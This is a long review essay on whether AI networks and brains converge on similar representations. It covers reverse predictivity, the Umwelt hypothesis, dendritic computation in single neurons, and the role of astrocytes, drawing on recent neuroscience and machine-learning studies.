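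*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that several teams have bet tens of millions of dollars on predicting the brain by training large networks directly on brain data, and that Meta, Stanford and the implant company Neuralink all released or began such models this year. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict the brain will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Mineault argues that if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is roughly right, researchers should expect convergence by default and study the places where capable networks and brains diverge.

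### Are better models more like the brain?

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026), a companion essay to the debate, lists ways that networks and brains diverge, starting with prediction scores. Networks account for about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), roughly the level that Yamins and colleagues' network reached in 2014. Scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years, while AI vision has improved enormously.

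Mineault recalls the neuroscientist James DiCarlo saying around 2018 that newer models seemed to be getting less brainlike. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued this at length in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). They found a turning point at about 70% accuracy, the share of photographs for which a network's top answer is correct. Above it, more accurate networks explained less of the variance in the responses of high-level visual neurons and agreed less with human judgments.

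Networks seem to reach these accuracies by using features that IT doesn't encode. The neural harmonizer, a training routine that pushes a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, removed the trade-off between accuracy and prediction of IT. So whether prediction of IT declines as accuracy rises depends on what else the training rewards.

For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size and the amount of data. Larger networks with more data kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match with neurons levelled off.

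The two papers agree that scale alone won't make networks match neurons any better. They disagree about behaviour, perhaps because "behaviour" covers several things. A network can confuse a dog with a bear about as often as people do while relying on a different part of the dog. A benchmark that counts confusions would then show progress that wouldn't appear on one that tracks which parts matter.

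These results seem to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that more accurate vision models predicted human brain scans better. But the correlation could be positive across a wide range of models even if prediction gets worse among the most accurate ones. Each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons, which could hide a mismatch that electrodes detect at individual recording sites. No study discussed here has compared the same models on both kinds of recording, so both explanations are only plausible.

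The match also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared macaques passively viewing images with macaques performing an object recognition task. The researchers expected a better match during the task because the networks were optimized for object recognition, but the networks predicted IT activity somewhat less well. The drop was much larger 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds, which fits the idea that these networks lack the feedback loops that shape later activity. IT activity during the task also predicted which images the animals got right better than activity during passive viewing did, so the networks matched IT less well when its activity was more closely related to behaviour.

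Language models need separate treatment because their training data comes from people. In *From Language to Cognition*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training and compared them with the human language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. The models matched the brain more closely as they learned the rules of language. The match was much less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Here too, similarity stopped rising reliably with ability: once the models were better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement didn't consistently bring a closer match to brain activity or reading behaviour. The reason may be less worrying in this case. Human reasoning takes place largely outside the language network, so better reasoning wouldn't obviously make a model resemble that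 network more closely, and recordings from the network can't show whether a model reasons as people do.

Researchers can also deliberately make models more brainlike. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes brain-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained language model's representations to fit brain activity recorded during a natural task. A high brain-similarity score after brain-tuning is therefore not evidence that models become brainlike by themselves.

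### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model predicts neural activity from a network's units. Irrelevant units do little to reduce its accuracy, because the regression can give them weights near zero. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) instead predicted the network's units from neurons. If a network and a brain represented the same things, neurons should predict the units about as well as the units predict neurons.

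The method swaps the two sides of the regression, so that neural responses predict each unit of the network, and researchers average the scores over all units. For example, a network might have four units, for an object's shape, size and texture and for the sharpness of the photograph, while a brain has two neurons, for shape and size. The network predicts both neurons perfectly, so the forward score is 100%, but the neurons can predict only two of the four units, so the reverse score is 50%.

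York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 1,320 photographs or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including faces, cars, chairs and animals such as bears and zebras, against natural, indoor or outdoor scenes. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings, schematic forms and artistic variations. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, used neural recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques.

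Models that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units whose activity could not be predicted from those responses. Muzellec and Kar describe these units as reflecting "biologically inaccessible dimensions". When they used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the scores were similar in both directions, which they take as confirmation that the asymmetry between networks and brains is a real mismatch.

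That control rules out some simple faults in the method, but it can't rule out an effect of recording too few neurons. Two similar samples of neurons from two similar brains should predict each other about equally well in both directions, however few neurons each sample contains. Researchers can read every unit in a network, but electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of IT, so some of the "inaccessible" dimensions might be present in neurons that nobody recorded. Testing whether the reverse scores level off as researchers add neurons would help exclude this.

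Behavioural evidence makes it less likely that the asymmetry is due only to sampling. Muzellec and Kar separate "common" units, which the neurons predict well, from "unique" ones, which they don't. In their *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), an earlier account of the project, the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how accurately both people and macaques told objects apart. Likewise, the neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour. If the unique units merely corresponded to unrecorded neurons, there would be no particular reason for them to be worse at predicting behaviour.

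Adversarial training also helps here. Mineault reports that neurons predicted the units of adversarially trained networks better than those of standard ones. He suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features, such as faint patterns that happen to go with a label in the training photographs but help little elsewhere. Adversarial training penalizes relying on these features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

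Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to shrink the asymmetry directly by controlling how a network spreads its activity over dimensions. They assumed that the share of variance in the i-th strongest dimension is roughly proportional to

1 / i^α

With α = 1, the tenth dimension has 1/10 of the variance of the first, and with α = 1.5 it has about 1/32. A higher α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. Researchers trained a vision network, without using brain data, to recognize two altered versions of the same picture as the same, and added a penalty when α differed from a target value.

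The reverse score rose from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in the networks with the highest α, and the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in forward prediction modest, but these figures imply that the forward score fell considerably, from roughly 60% to about 33%. Rounding makes the 60% uncertain, but the fall is sizable even with a generous allowance for it.

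The reverse score can also mislead, because a network can score well by being simple. A network that registered only brightness would be easy to predict from a brain, but it would be a poor model of vision. Mineault reports values of α close to 1 in mouse and macaque primary visual cortex, an earlier stage of the visual system. The reverse score was highest for networks with values between 1.2 and 1.6, so some of the gain may have come from making the network simpler rather than more like a brain.

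### A small shared core and many unshared dimensions

The choice of measure affects the size of a score, which network ranks as most brainlike, and which layer corresponds to which brain area, as Ansh Soni and colleagues showed in *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (2024). Gröger and colleagues' correction had a comparable effect on comparisons between networks. Confounds in the pictures can also cause representational similarity analysis to give high scores to provably dissimilar systems.

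Chen and Bonner found that a few dimensions shared by many networks accounted for essentially all of a network's measured resemblance to the brain, whereas Muzellec and Kar found many network units with no counterpart in the brain. This apparent contradiction is partly due to measurement. Mineault points out that the methods used to find the shared dimensions give most weight to dimensions in which activity varies strongly, and very little to the many in which it varies only slightly.

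To see how large the effect can be, suppose a network has 10 units with a variance of 100 each, which the brain shares, and 90 units with a variance of 1 each, which it doesn't. The 10 high-variance units supply 1,000 of the total variance of 1,090, or 92%. Representational similarity analysis uses distances between pictures, which depend almost entirely on the high-variance units, so the network looks very much like the brain. Reverse predictivity scores each unit relative to that unit's own variance and then averages the scores. If the neurons predict the 10 high-variance units perfectly and the other 90 not at all, the same network scores 10%, and both results are correct.

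This can't be the full explanation, however. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reduced each model to 50 dimensions and found that model-specific dimensions still affected how a model arranged the images as much as universal ones did. So some of the differences between networks are large, and they remain even when the finest detail is left out.

Dimensions along which a network's activity varies little can still affect its output if later layers amplify them. Adversarial images exploit this amplification, using changes too small for people to notice to flip a network's answer. The dimensions that vary most may be a good guide to a network's behaviour on everyday photographs, but an average similarity score gives little assurance about unusual inputs, which are the ones that worry alignment researchers.

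Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that the flexibility of encoding models, which have many adjustable weights, can hide real differences between a network and a brain. They add that averaging scores over large brain areas or many pictures can also hide differences, because two models with equal averages may succeed on different pictures.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

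Bosch and colleagues also offer a different explanation of why networks and brains partly match. Their hypothesis draws on *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and lacks the colour red. The hypothesis is that a system's representations depend on its constraints, meaning its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and resources. A network's constraints include its design, training data and objective. Two systems would therefore share representations to the extent that their constraints overlap.

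The Platonic hypothesis explains the same overlap as convergence on a common representation, which implies that whatever a system doesn't share with other good systems is error. Bosch and colleagues argue that an unshared representation may be exactly right for the system that has it. High-resolution vision uses energy and takes time, and an animal trying to spot the blurry shape of a predator may be better off without it.

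Differences between systems are often systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that help them navigate by the stars. People who learn to read develop a brain region for written words, and some who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to Pokémon. Networks that rely on texture all differ from human vision in the same way, which random error wouldn't produce.

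The animal examples are weaker than they seem, because Huh and colleagues already accept that systems receiving different information can't converge completely, and bees and people receive different information from their eyes. The plateau in neural prediction is a more serious challenge because it occurs even when networks and brains receive the same images. It is hard to reconcile with steady convergence on one shared model, but it would make sense if the training objective keeps the network away from the brain's solution.

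Bosch and colleagues think earlier studies found so much agreement because they tested such similar systems. People took and framed the photographs and named the categories, and engineers borrowed parts of the networks' design from human vision. All of these models therefore share a human-centred Umwelt, or perceptual world. Even if a survey finds that they cluster with human brains, it doesn't show that every capable system would.

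The decisive experiment would therefore use systems with much less human input. Bosch and colleagues propose more varied designs, objectives and data, including data from senses such as smell and echolocation. A fair test of the Platonic view would give the networks the same information but different goals. Researchers might train several networks on the same recordings of a meadow, some to find nectar and others to avoid birds, and then make them all progressively larger. Universal convergence would gain support if the representations became more alike as the networks grew, and the Umwelt hypothesis would gain support if they settled into stable groups according to goal.

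Another test is whether unshared dimensions follow ecological constraints at all, and an existing result is a problem for Bosch and colleagues here. Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions were specific to one network even among networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks had the same Umwelt in every respect that matters to the hypothesis, so their differences look like accidents of training, which fits the Platonic hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues cite variation between random starts as support for their view, even though random starting weights are not an ecological constraint.

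The Umwelt hypothesis also needs a way to measure the overlap between constraints before researchers compare representations. It allows for some universal representations, such as one for solid obstacles, and for different constraints to overlap "on a deeper structural level". Without an independent measure, researchers could count almost any similarity as evidence of an overlap they had missed.

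Both hypotheses predict that a model trained on human writing and photographs would resemble people, either because it models the same reality (the Platonic view) or because it inherits their Umwelt. Their predictions differ when training moves away from human material, for instance when an AI learns mostly from the results of its own actions. Its representations should stay close to those of other capable systems, including people, on the Platonic view, but could drift as far as its new goals and surroundings take them on the Umwelt view.

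## What a single neuron's dendrites compute

Dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, which an artificial unit's single weighted sum can't represent. Neuroscientists once thought the sum described dendrites fairly well, because they pictured a dendrite as a leaky cable that carries signals to the cell body, where the adding happens. A signal from a distant synapse arrives weaker than one from nearby, but an artificial unit can represent that with a smaller weight. The spikes matter for convergence because Yamins and Nayebi's proof that hard tasks force two networks to match covers only units built on a single weighted sum.

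### How a dendrite produces a spike

Many synapses contain NMDA receptors, channels that let current into the dendrite only if two conditions hold. The sending neuron must have released glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, and the voltage around the synapse must already be higher than usual, because at rest a magnesium ion plugs the channel. In Jahr and Stevens's standard formula, the unplugged share of the channels at a voltage of V millivolts is

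B = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−γV))

where γ sets how steeply the share rises with voltage. With γ = 0.08, a value from simulations of rat neurons, B is about 1% at −70 millivolts, which is near a neuron's resting voltage, and about 25% at −30.

When several neighbouring synapses become active together, they raise the local voltage, which unplugs more channels and raises the voltage further. With enough active synapses, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a jump in voltage much larger than the sum of the separate inputs. The same number of active synapses scattered over the whole neuron might produce no spike.

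In *Local processors*, Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) review the kinds of dendritic spike in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. An NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along its branch. Sodium spikes also stay local but last only a few milliseconds. Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, a long branch that rises from the cell body towards the surface of the cortex. They can last hundreds of milliseconds and spread widely, and one that reaches the cell body makes the neuron fire a rapid burst.

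The location of these spikes matters because different inputs arrive in different places. Sensory signals mostly reach the basal dendrites, which surround the cell body, while feedback from other brain areas mostly reaches the far end of the apical dendrite. When the neuron fires, the spike also travels back up the dendrites. If feedback arrives at that moment, the two together can trigger a calcium spike and a burst. Hu and colleagues suggest that this lets a single neuron associate something in the surroundings with its context.

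### A neuron as a two-layer network

The simplest way to add dendrites to the artificial unit is to treat each branch as a unit. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, set this model beside the ordinary unit, h = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b). A neuron with K branches applies σ once per branch and then adds up the results:

dⱼ = σ(Σ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

h = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K

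Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of input i on branch j. For example, suppose a neuron has two branches with two synapses each. All the weights are 1, each branch has a bias of −1, and σ replaces negative totals with zero. If both synapses on one branch are active, that branch gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the other gives 0, so h is 1. If one synapse on each branch is active, both branches give 1 − 1 = 0, so h is 0. An ordinary unit with the same four weights gets a total of 2 in both cases, so its output is the same.

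A branch in this model can compute anything an ordinary unit can, but the neuron sends out only the sum of its branches' results. The next neuron receives nothing that identifies which branches contributed.

### The XOR problem

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the classic example of a function an ordinary unit can't compute. It is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To compute XOR, it has to stay silent when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. It also has to fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then the total with both inputs on is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit fires when it should be silent.

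The proof assumes that a unit which fires at some total also fires at any higher total. A dendrite whose response peaks and then falls doesn't obey that assumption. With both weights set to 1, the results are:

| Inputs that are on | Total | Ordinary unit with threshold 0.5 | Dendrite that peaks at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two ordinary branches could also compute it, using σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁), but each input would have to excite one branch and inhibit the other. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, so a brain would usually need extra cells for this, whereas the dendrite with the falling response needs only excitation.

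Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a response of this shape in human tissue. They recorded from the dendrites of layer 2 and 3 pyramidal neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. The dendrites produced a previously unknown kind of spike that was largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank as the stimulus got stronger. The spikes continued when the researchers blocked sodium channels and stopped when they blocked calcium channels.

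Gidon and colleagues report that the spikes lasted 4.4 milliseconds on average and measured about 44 millivolts. Of 39 cells, 27 produced repeated spikes, at around five per second, and 12 produced only one. The spikes also appeared in neurons from other cortical areas of tumour patients, so epilepsy is less likely to have caused them, but this check involved only four cells from three people.

According to Medical Xpress (2020), the XOR result came from a computer model based on these recordings. In the model, either of two groups of inputs could set off a calcium spike in the apical dendrite, but both groups together could not. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that some branches of the model neuron acted as AND gates, because their NMDA spikes needed several inputs at once, and that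 the cell body acted as an OR gate.

Later descriptions tend to blur the difference between what was recorded and what was simulated. In their review, for example, Hu and colleagues describe the calcium spike as capable of implementing XOR within a single branch, without mentioning that the demonstration was a simulation. The recordings do establish the surprising part, the falling response, but they don't show whether a living brain delivers inputs to these dendrites in a pattern that makes use of it. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that they lacked information about how the dendrites operate when the whole brain is active, and that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species, so the human ones might not be special.

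### Fitting a deep network to one neuron

XOR is only one function. To measure the complexity of everything a neuron does, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a simulated neuron (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021). The simulation was a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a realistic branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed it random input spikes and trained each network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would fire.

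The network's predictions of firing were scored by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

As a trial run, the team imitated the textbook neuron, which only adds up its recent inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough to reach an AUC of 0.997. The detailed neuron was much harder to imitate, and networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next failed at all the sizes the team tried. A good fit required a temporally convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every moment to a window of recent activity, with seven layers of 128 channels each. Its AUC was 0.9911, and it explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage.

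Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, leaving simpler excitatory synapses. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units now did equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. So most of the depth came from the NMDA receptors rather than from the branching shape or the other channels, which all remained. Removing the receptors also made the neuron almost unresponsive to input at the far end of its apical dendrite. The fitted network's weights for synapses there were almost zero, even though the simulated dendrite still produced occasional calcium spikes. If the same is true of real neurons, NMDA receptors are much of the reason that feedback from other brain areas can influence those neurons.

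In a smaller test, Beniaguev and colleagues simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with four hidden units could imitate it. One of those units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The branch was therefore sensitive to the order of its inputs as well as their number, which an ordinary unit cannot detect if it takes in all its inputs at once.

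The well-known figure of seven layers is an upper limit. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a much smaller network might suffice with a better design or training method. The figure also describes a simulation driven by random inputs. A real neuron may use only a small part of what it can do, or do things the simulation leaves out.

### Human and rodent neurons

In 2026 the same laboratory compared simulations of 12 human neurons and 12 rat neurons, each based on the shape of a real cell. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and its preprint is *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues). A press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), described human neurons as significantly more complex than those of "other mammals", but rats were the only other species in the study.

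Instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate each neuron, Aizenbud and colleagues trained the same three-layer network on all of them and measured how well it did. They turned the AUC into a functional complexity index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9, so a neuron that is harder to imitate scores higher. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22.

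The index magnifies small differences, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Converting the averages back gives an AUC of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for the human neurons, but it imitated both kinds very well. The trained networks, which the researchers released on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*, show that every human neuron in the published results was harder to imitate than every rat neuron. They also show that three layers reached about 0.997 on simulated layer 5 cells from rats. Those cells had simpler dendrites than the cell Beniaguev and colleagues used, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the number of layers needed to imitate a neuron clearly depends on the details of the simulation.

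Size accounted for much of the difference. The dendrites' total surface area alone explained 74% of the variance in the index across the 24 neurons. Synapses also contributed, because the simulated human synapses had NMDA receptors with a stronger and steeper response to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every neuron rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

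Other comparisons also find human neurons larger and their branches more independent:

| | Human | Rodent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of dendrites per neuron, layers 2 and 3 | 11.6 mm | 5.5 mm (mouse) | measured |
| Neurons per cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | 25,700 | 137,600 (mouse) | measured |
| Speed of signals along the apical dendrite | 0.9 m/s | 0.7 m/s (rat) | recorded |
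| NMDA spikes that one neuron can produce independently at once | about 25 | 14 (rat) | simulated |
| Functional complexity index | 0.38 | 0.22 (rat) | simulated |

The lengths and densities come from *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025), and the signal speeds and spike counts come from Shapira and colleagues' review. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) explains why size should make branches more independent. Signals fade more along long dendrites, so activity on one distant branch affects the others less.

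One of two problems with the comparison is the number of inputs. Aizenbud and colleagues placed one excitatory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite in both species, so the larger human neurons received more inputs. But Kanari and colleagues cite densities of 0.88 synapses per micrometre in humans and 2.15 in mice. At those densities, a human neuron has around 10,000 synapses and a mouse neuron around 12,000, even though the human neuron has twice as much dendrite. If rats resemble mice in this respect, some of the human advantage may come from inputs that real human neurons don't have.

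The other problem is a serious conflict in the evidence about NMDA receptors, which Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge. In one set of recordings, human neurons from layers 2 and 3 were less able than rodent neurons to produce NMDA spikes, apparently because their dendrites are thicker and need more input to reach the threshold. The simulated dendrites also lacked the calcium channels behind the spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded, so real human neurons could be more complex than the simulated ones. Although human neurons are fairly clearly bigger than rodent neurons, it is much less clear how much more they compute.

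### Is a complicated neuron just a small network?

Beniaguev and colleagues' result can count against the idea that dendrites make brains fundamentally different. If an artificial network can imitate a neuron, then a brain made of such neurons is still a network of weighted sums, just a larger one than the number of neurons suggests. The dendrite that computes XOR is easy to replace in this way. With a σ that sets negative totals to zero, two ordinary units and a third that combines them do the same job:

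σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

Modeling a whole brain this way would take a large but not absurd amount of computation. Seven layers of 128 channels make 896 units. Shapira and colleagues say the human cortex has around 16 billion neurons, so replacing each with such a network would take roughly 14 trillion units. That is probably an overestimate for rat-like neurons, since seven layers is an upper limit, but human neurons might need more.

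If the reply is right, dendrites should make an artificial network more efficient but not let it learn anything that an ordinary network of similar size can't. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing dendritic and ordinary networks with the same number of weights. For example, a layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs each has 64 weights, as does a layer of 4 dendritic neurons with 4 branches each and 4 inputs per branch. They rebuilt ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, with dendritic neurons and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

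The dendritic versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks with the same number of weights, if they had at least a quarter as many neurons as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true after the researchers removed 85% of the weights, and they reached similar conclusions with other designs, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. So the branches added little or no capacity. They helped by greatly reducing how many numbers the network passed from layer to layer, because each neuron sends out one sum instead of a separate result for every branch.

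This saves considerable energy on current hardware. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Long-distance communication in brains also uses a lot of energy, and the axons take up a lot of space, so evolution may have favoured dendrites for much the same reason.

*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) seems to contradict this. Its dendritic networks beat ordinary ones on several image classification tasks with far fewer weights. They were also less prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training examples that don't hold for new ones. Most of their units responded to several image categories, whereas units in the ordinary networks tended to specialize in one.

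Panayiota Poirazi co-wrote both papers, and Wu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile them. Chavlis and Poirazi copied the wiring of dendrites as well as their branches, so each branch received a limited selection of the inputs. They didn't separate the effect of having fewer connections from the effect of the nonlinear branches. Wu and colleagues did, and found that the nonlinear branches made little difference to accuracy. That fits the reply well, because an ordinary network can have sparse connections too.

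Wu and colleagues' branches are much simpler than real ones, though. Their response never peaks and then falls, and they have no NMDA spikes to carry the effect of one input over to the next. The experiments therefore support the reply for simplified dendrites. For realistic dendrites, the main support is still Beniaguev and colleagues' successful imitation of a simulated neuron.

Hu and colleagues see a parallel to dendrites in another artificial design, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network. Instead of multiplying each input by a weight, it passes each input through its own adjustable curve and then adds up the results. The parallel is weaker than it appears, because neighbouring inputs on a dendrite affect each other before the neuron adds them up, while a Kolmogorov-Arnold unit transforms each input separately. Such a unit can't compute XOR either, because its totals for "neither" and "both"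 always add up to the same number as its totals for the two single inputs.

Dendrites also complicate comparisons between brains and networks, because an electrode that records a neuron's spikes picks up only the final output, after the cell has combined the results from its branches. If the branches are the real units, these recordings leave out a layer of the brain's computation, and a network could match the outputs while reaching them by different steps. Some of the network units that Muzellec and Kar couldn't predict from neurons might have counterparts in individual branches. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems might still apply to a brain if each branch counted as a unit, but a branch that is sensitive to the order of its inputs doesn't behave like a fixed σ.

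The reply also leaves out learning. Training an artificial network adjusts the weights in every layer. In a neuron, as Beniaguev and colleagues note, experience would change only the synapses, which correspond to the first of the seven layers. The other six represent the fixed electrical behaviour of the dendrites. A cortex made of such neurons would alternate trainable layers with stacks of fixed ones, and nobody designs artificial networks like that. Two systems could therefore be capable of the same functions but differ in which ones they learn easily.

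Some evidence suggests that extra units don't always make up for missing dendrites during learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) trained networks on many reinforcement learning tasks, which ordinary networks handle badly because the adjustments for one task interfere with those for another. A three-layer network with dendrites far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network that had 500,000 more weights. But the dendritic network also kept most of its units inactive at any one time, which by itself reduces interference, so the dendrites may explain only part of its advantage.

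## What astrocytes add to neural computation

Roughly half the cells in the human brain are glial cells, not neurons. The best-studied kind is the astrocyte, a star-shaped cell whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Experiments in fish, flies and mice strongly suggest that astrocytes do more than housekeeping tasks such as regulating blood flow and clearing debris, which neuroscientists long thought were their only role. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much astrocytes compute.

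### How an astrocyte can change a synapse

One human astrocyte covers 270,000 to 2 million synapses, according to *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023). In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, astrocytes wrap up to 60% of synapses. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a tripartite synapse because it has three parts: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte's extension.

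Astrocytes show little electrical activity, but they respond to neurons with calcium signals. When a neuron releases transmitter at a synapse, receptors on a nearby astrocyte branch detect it, and the calcium level inside the branch rises. The calcium can make the astrocyte release chemicals that strengthen or weaken the synapse. Astrocytes can respond within a few hundred milliseconds, and their responses can last for minutes, far longer than a neuron's spike. Calcium also spreads within the cell, and in waves from one astrocyte to the next. An astrocyte can therefore keep a trace of activity after the neurons have stopped firing, and may affect synapses that were not involved in that activity.

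An astrocyte takes part in computation only if its activity carries information that the circuit uses. None of the evidence above proves that astrocytes do this. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, a 2025 review, describes how hippocampal astrocytes release lactate to fuel neurons while a memory forms. Cutting off this fuel could ruin the memory even if the astrocytes compute nothing, just as unplugging a computer ruins its calculation.

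*Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* (2021) sets a demanding standard of evidence. Under that standard, researchers should observe calcium in the astrocytes of an awake, behaving animal, reduce it by deleting a gene only in those cells, and then find a change in the circuit or the animal's behaviour.

### Zebrafish that give up

The best-known evidence comes from zebrafish larvae, which swim along with a moving visual scene to hold their position. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Mu and colleagues put larvae in a virtual reality where the scene normally moved with each swim as if the fish had gone forward. When they switched this feedback off, so that swimming had no effect on the scene, the fish eventually stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

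Mu and colleagues recorded calcium across the brain in neurons and radial astrocytes, the fish's closest equivalent of mammalian astrocytes. Hindbrain neurons that release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator linked to arousal and effort, responded to failed swims, and calcium built up in the radial astrocytes as the failures continued. Stimulating either the neurons or the astrocytes made the fish passive, and blocking the astrocytes' noradrenaline receptors suppressed the passivity.

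A slow signal can keep a tally simply. Suppose each failed swim adds 1 to the calcium level, a tenth of the calcium drains away between attempts, and the fish gives up when the level reaches 5. The level is about 4.7 after six failures and 5.2 after seven, so the fish gives up after the seventh. If half the calcium drained away between attempts, the level would never rise above 2 and the fish would keep swimming.

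The same laboratory later traced how the glia stop the swimming. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) found that noradrenaline raises calcium in the glia, which then release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming.

Several experiments support this chain. When Chen and colleagues gave the glia an extra pump that removes calcium, the fish released less ATP after futile swims and stayed passive for less time. Activating the glia raised ATP even while a drug kept neurons from firing. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish give up less. But when the researchers blocked the glial response to noradrenaline, the fish still struggled harder at first, so that early effort doesn't seem to need glial calcium.

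These results nearly meet the 2021 standard. The glial signal clearly does more than feed neurons, but what it represents is less certain. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that the same noradrenaline neurons drive much of the glial response to low oxygen, and that stimulating them changes swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. The glia may therefore track a broader range of problems than failed swims.

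### Noradrenaline and memory in other animals

*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) is a companion study in mice. The researchers recorded from slices of adult hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakened the synapses, as expected. This effect disappeared when they deleted the gene for one noradrenaline receptor in astrocytes, but not when they deleted it in neurons. The astrocytes again acted through ATP and adenosine, although here the adenosine made the sending neurons release less transmitter.

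When Lefton and colleagues suppressed astrocyte calcium in three other ways, around a fifth of the effect remained. They think this is because the suppression was incomplete, but acknowledge that neurons might account for 20–30% of the effect. The gene deletions favour incomplete suppression. The gene was not completely deleted from neurons either, which could hide a contribution from them. But in astrocytes, an even smaller measured loss of the gene was enough to remove the effect. These results concern one effect at one type of synapse in a slice, so they don't show that noradrenaline always acts through astrocytes.

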